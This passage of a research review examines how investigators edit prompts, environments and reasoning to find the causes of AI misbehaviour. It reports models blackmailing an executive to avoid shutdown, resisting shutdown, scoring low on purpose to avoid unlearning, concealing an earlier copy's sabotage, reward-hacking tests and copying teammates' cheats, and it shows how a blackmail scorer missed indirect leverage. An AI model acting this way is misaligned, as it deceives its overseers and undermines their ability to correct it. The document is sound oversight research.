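Aditya and Gerson conclude that ethical concern was the largest cause, with about three times the effect of any other edit. The table supports a weaker claim, because removing the sentence about the automated workflow had nearly half the effect of ethical concern. Some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance. If each rate came from about 100 runs, the standard error of a difference would be about 7 percentage points.

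Changing the recipient had an even larger effect than removing the ethical problem. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to investors and 56% to a potential buyer, but only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model disclosed it mainly to protect people who might lose money. The low rates for reporters and regulators fit this explanation, since someone concerned only with human rights would have good reason to tell them. But a new recipient also changes the purpose of the email and what it would normally contain, so even a person appalled by the surveillance might not mention it to the landlord.

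### Causes that hide one another

Changing Myanmar to Sweden on its own lowered disclosure by only 6 points. After Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical and legal concerns and the suggestion that the email misled investors, the same change lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%. If a model has several reasons to act and any one of them is enough, removing one changes nothing while the others remain. An overseer who tests edits only one at a time may therefore dismiss a real cause. Testing every combination of seven edits would require 128 versions of the environment, or 12,800 runs at 100 runs each.

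An edit can also have different effects in different settings. Aditya and Gerson wrote a similar scenario in which the surveillance was used to move people off land needed for government projects. A general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, but citing specific laws cut it only to 46%. In a scenario about finding new nicotine users among young adults, neither statement lowered the rate by more than 9 points. Aditya and Gerson could not explain the large drop in the surveillance scenario.

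The model's account of its motives depended on how it was asked. When it had to justify each change to the email, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics. When it had to rank its motives afterwards, it put human rights first. In a third test, after 70 of the runs with disclosure, the model was asked whether it had wanted to protect the investors or to hold the company accountable, and it chose protection every time. These answers can support either a mainly ethical or a mainly protective motive, so they add little to the results of the edits.

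### Edits that change more than intended

In another test, Aditya and Gerson gave models an easy maths exam along with a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning" instead. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs and o3 in about 32%. R1's reasoning showed that it often thought the user wanted a low score. In their companion post on designing environments, edits meant to clarify the user's wishes lowered the rates to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. They conclude that confusion, rather than self-protection, fully explained the low scores.

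That conclusion is too strong, because the edits also made the threat less prominent. They lengthened the document and either marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers or moved it to a list of past changes at the end. Even a model that wanted to be deployed might have paid less attention to the threat in the edited document. When Aditya and Gerson left the document unchanged and told R1 that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still scored 50% or less in 35% of runs. In one of these runs, it reasoned that "we must avoid being too good at arithmetic to be deployed". They take such reasoning as a sign that R1 gave the document priority over the clarification, but a model that wanted to be deployed would probably reason this way too.

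The number-guessing game is a clearer example of an edit with a side effect. Kimi K2 Thinking, a different model from Moonshot, cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented the game as a test of ability and in 56.5% when the game was presented as casual. The casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Removing the test framing may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the 20 points measured. Aditya and Gerson noticed the side effect only because they read the model's reasoning before and after the edit.

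Gerson and Aditya derive five rules from building more than 20 environments. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and should not be what one would expect from the model's training. The instructions should have only one reasonable interpretation, nothing in the environment should hint that the model is meant to misbehave, and the situation should be realistic. The first two rules make an investigation instructive, and the other three remove innocent explanations for bad behaviour.

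They acknowledge that their own environments break some of these rules. For example, it is unsurprising that a model trained to be honest discloses honestly in the funding email, and a real test would be unlikely to reveal where its answer is stored. They add that current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the scenario is somewhat contrived.

The rule against hints also casts doubt on one of Aditya and Gerson's more striking findings. They asked DeepSeek R1 to take a maths test and report anything suspicious. Its files contained a note, apparently from an earlier copy of the model, which said that the copy had made the questions easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note said that an employee had changed the questions. The difference was much larger than in other models. Aditya and Gerson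 conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. But the note also said that the earlier copy had lied about the changes, and gave a reason for lying. Deleting one sentence that asked the reader to understand, or replacing it with advice to decide independently, greatly reduced concealment. R1 did respond to who wrote the note, but its concealment also seems to have depended on the note's encouragement.

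These methods still cannot answer some questions about motive. *Model Incrimination* reports an attempt to show that Kimi K2 Thinking did not believe it was going against the user's wishes when it took shortcuts. The argument relied on finding no sign of such a belief, and confounds limited confidence in the conclusion.

A model may also recognise an edited scenario as a test, as Kimi K2.5 sometimes did in the funding-email runs. Aditya and Gerson excluded the runs in which it said so, always fewer than 10%, but could not exclude any in which it noticed without saying so.

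### A scorer that missed the misbehaviour

Prism, a 2026 system built on Anthropic's Claude Code, automates this kind of investigation. One agent proposes hypotheses, a second plans the edits, a third runs them, and a fourth compares the results without access to the hypothesis. In a demonstration, Prism studied a scenario Anthropic published in 2025, in which a company's AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him.

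Prism made small edits to the prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One edit removed instructions that encouraged the model to work independently, told it not to wait for confirmation, and asked it to consider whether it could keep pursuing its goals. Another told the model that others would read its private notes. Prism then compared the test's built-in score with its own measurements of the emails.

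| Measure | Original prompt | Three instructions removed | Original prompt | Notes monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in blackmail score | 78% | 26% | 85% | 60% |
| Model used the affair to put pressure on the executive directly | 74% | 26% | 81% | 55% |
| Model used the affair as leverage in any way | 96% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

The first two columns are from 50 runs each and the last two from 80 each. When the instructions were removed, the model mostly switched to asking sympathetic colleagues to put pressure on the executive. The built-in scorer counted only runs in which the model emailed the executive himself and used the word "blackmail" or "leverage", so it missed this change and recorded a two-thirds drop in blackmail. A developer who relied on the score would have chosen this edit, even though it made the blackmail harder to trace.

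Prism's report treats the model as equally willing to use leverage after the edits. Neither fall in the bottom row is statistically significant, but there were too few runs to rule out a real fall of 15 points in either case.

In an earlier experiment, Prism tried to separate the effect of the content of a sentence encouraging independence from the effect of changing the prompt at all. It deleted the sentence in one version and replaced it with a neutral sentence of similar length in another. Both versions removed the encouragement, so either effect could explain the apparent drop in the rate of open threats (from 30% to 12% and 10%). A better control would keep the sentence and change something unrelated, or reword the sentence without changing its meaning, like the paraphrase baseline in audits of language models.

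Prism did catch another of its errors. According to an automated classifier, one edit had reduced Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%. With more runs and a more reliable classifier, the rates were 78% without the edit and 75% with it.

### Resampling the model's reasoning

Investigators can also edit what a model writes while it reasons. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using the same blackmail scenario with four reasoning models. They collected 20 chains of thought from each model that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes with the original's. A chain of 100 sentences therefore takes 10,000 continuations.

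A model may write a removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and measured a sentence's importance using only continuations in which it never returned:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $S_i$ is the sentence at position $i$, $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of the new continuation, and $\not\approx$ means that the two differ in meaning. $A$ and $A'$ are the outcomes with and without the idea, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are and is 0 when they are the same.

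Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, were the easiest to remove and scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two, about equally likely outcomes, that would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations.

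The experiment shows that writing such a sentence made little difference to what the model did next. It is weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was the motive, because the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt throughout, and a model could act on the threat without writing that it wants to survive. To test for that motive, an investigator would have to edit the emails so that nobody plans to shut the model down.

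Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern, into a model's chain of thought. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the models ended in blackmail. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon contradicted them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. If an overseer inserts a handwritten doubt and sees no change, the result is therefore weak evidence that doubts don't matter to the model.

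### Editing what other agents appear to have done

When agents work in teams, each agent's input includes the work of others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, edited this shared work to study how cheating spreads. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

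Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted the code. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cheated in only 7% of cases when working alone.

| Record shown to the agent | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat labelled as accepted, with a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 81 of 84 |
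| Same record without the labels | 74 of 84 |
| Same record without the sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Record with neither (from a separate experiment) | 54 of 84 |

The label and the sentence both suggest that the system approves of the cheat. Removing both reduced cheating by more than the sum of the separate reductions, perhaps because each partly makes up for the other's absence, as with the reasons for disclosure in the funding email. Most agents still cheated when both were removed, and they could also see working code in the record, so approval can't be the whole explanation.

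Two of Vaid's comparisons changed more than one feature. He attributes the first cheating in teams to the sentence about acceptance, because 30 of 68 agents given the sentence and an empty record cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents not given the sentence. But the agents given the sentence worked alone, while the others worked in teams. The low rate of cheating among lone agents in an earlier experiment suggests that the sentence was the main cause, though a direct comparison would have been better. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. The mention of a penalty may have contributed to the fall.

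Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat was more effective, reducing cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record had no labels. The warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

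Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the edited records, because apart from one planted cheater, Vaid did not choose which neighbours cheated. The effect did not appear on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

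The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Testing one agent alone would have badly underestimated how often the OpenAI models cheat in a team. An overseer can include the team in the test by editing the record, without running a whole network.

### Comparing what actions mean

After an agent has acted, an overseer may want to know what it would have done in a different situation. Reusing the random numbers behind a model's answer, as Chatzi and colleagues do, can give misleading results for agents. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the random numbers makes the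 agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so the method predicts that a cautious agent would act recklessly.

Pona and colleagues instead compare actions by a chosen aspect of their meaning, which they call an abstraction. Here it is whether the action is cautious or courageous. Their method has three steps. It notes that hiding from the bear was cautious, works out how likely a cautious action would be in the new scene given that observation, and converts the result back into a choice of options:

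$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

Here $s'$ is the new scene, $a'$ an action in it, and $y'$ the meaning of that action. Suppose the model would normally face the lion 50% of the time and choose the two cautious options 30% and 20% of the time. If the result of the second step is that the agent would have been cautious, the probabilities become 0%, 60% and 40%. The method requires only samples from the model, not access to its internals.

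In one test, they altered the internals of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% when they reused the random numbers. This shows that the method usually keeps the profession the same, as intended, but not that its biographies are closer to what the altered model would have written.

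Such a method can hide bias from an overseer who is checking for it. If a change of gender leads a model to write about nurses instead of surgeons, the overseer needs to see that dependence, and holding the profession fixed would hide it. The choice of abstraction also affects what an overseer can notice. In the blackmail scenario, "threatened the executive" and "used the affair as leverage" both reasonably describe the misbehaviour, but only the second covers the requests to colleagues.

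### Sets of outcomes with a guarantee

An agent's surroundings may also change between runs. Suppose a mobile network operator asks an agent to configure a base station and gets a disappointing result. Repeating the task with a new request would mix the effect of the request with the effects of changed traffic and radio conditions. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, try to hold those conditions fixed. They reuse the model's random numbers, estimate the hidden conditions from what happened in the original run, and run the new request in a simulator under the estimated conditions. The agent then writes a report on the simulated result.

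In 100 test cases with Llama 3 8B, a language model judged which report best matched the true counterfactual. It chose the report from the researchers' method in 92 cases and a report from rerunning the task in the other eight.

Because the hidden conditions are uncertain, one estimate may be wrong. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore generate several reports and keep a set of them. They choose the rules for accepting reports and for stopping, written $\hat\lambda$, so that

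$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda)\le\epsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $R$ is the probability that a set contains no report close enough to the true one. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the operator can be 95% confident of having chosen rules that fail in at most 10% of cases.

The method chooses its rules using 150 calibration cases for which the true counterfactual is known. With those values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a candidate set of rules tested alone is accepted if it fails in at most 8 of the 150 cases. Testing several candidates requires a stricter limit. If no candidate is accepted, the method gives no answer.

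The guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so the answer in any particular case may still be poor. It also requires knowing what would really have happened in the calibration cases. Farzaneh and colleagues knew this because their "real" network was a detailed simulation that they could rerun under identical conditions. An overseer investigating an agent that has emailed people or changed a company's files usually can't rerun events this way. The experiments also covered only a single request, action and report, and Farzaneh and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work.
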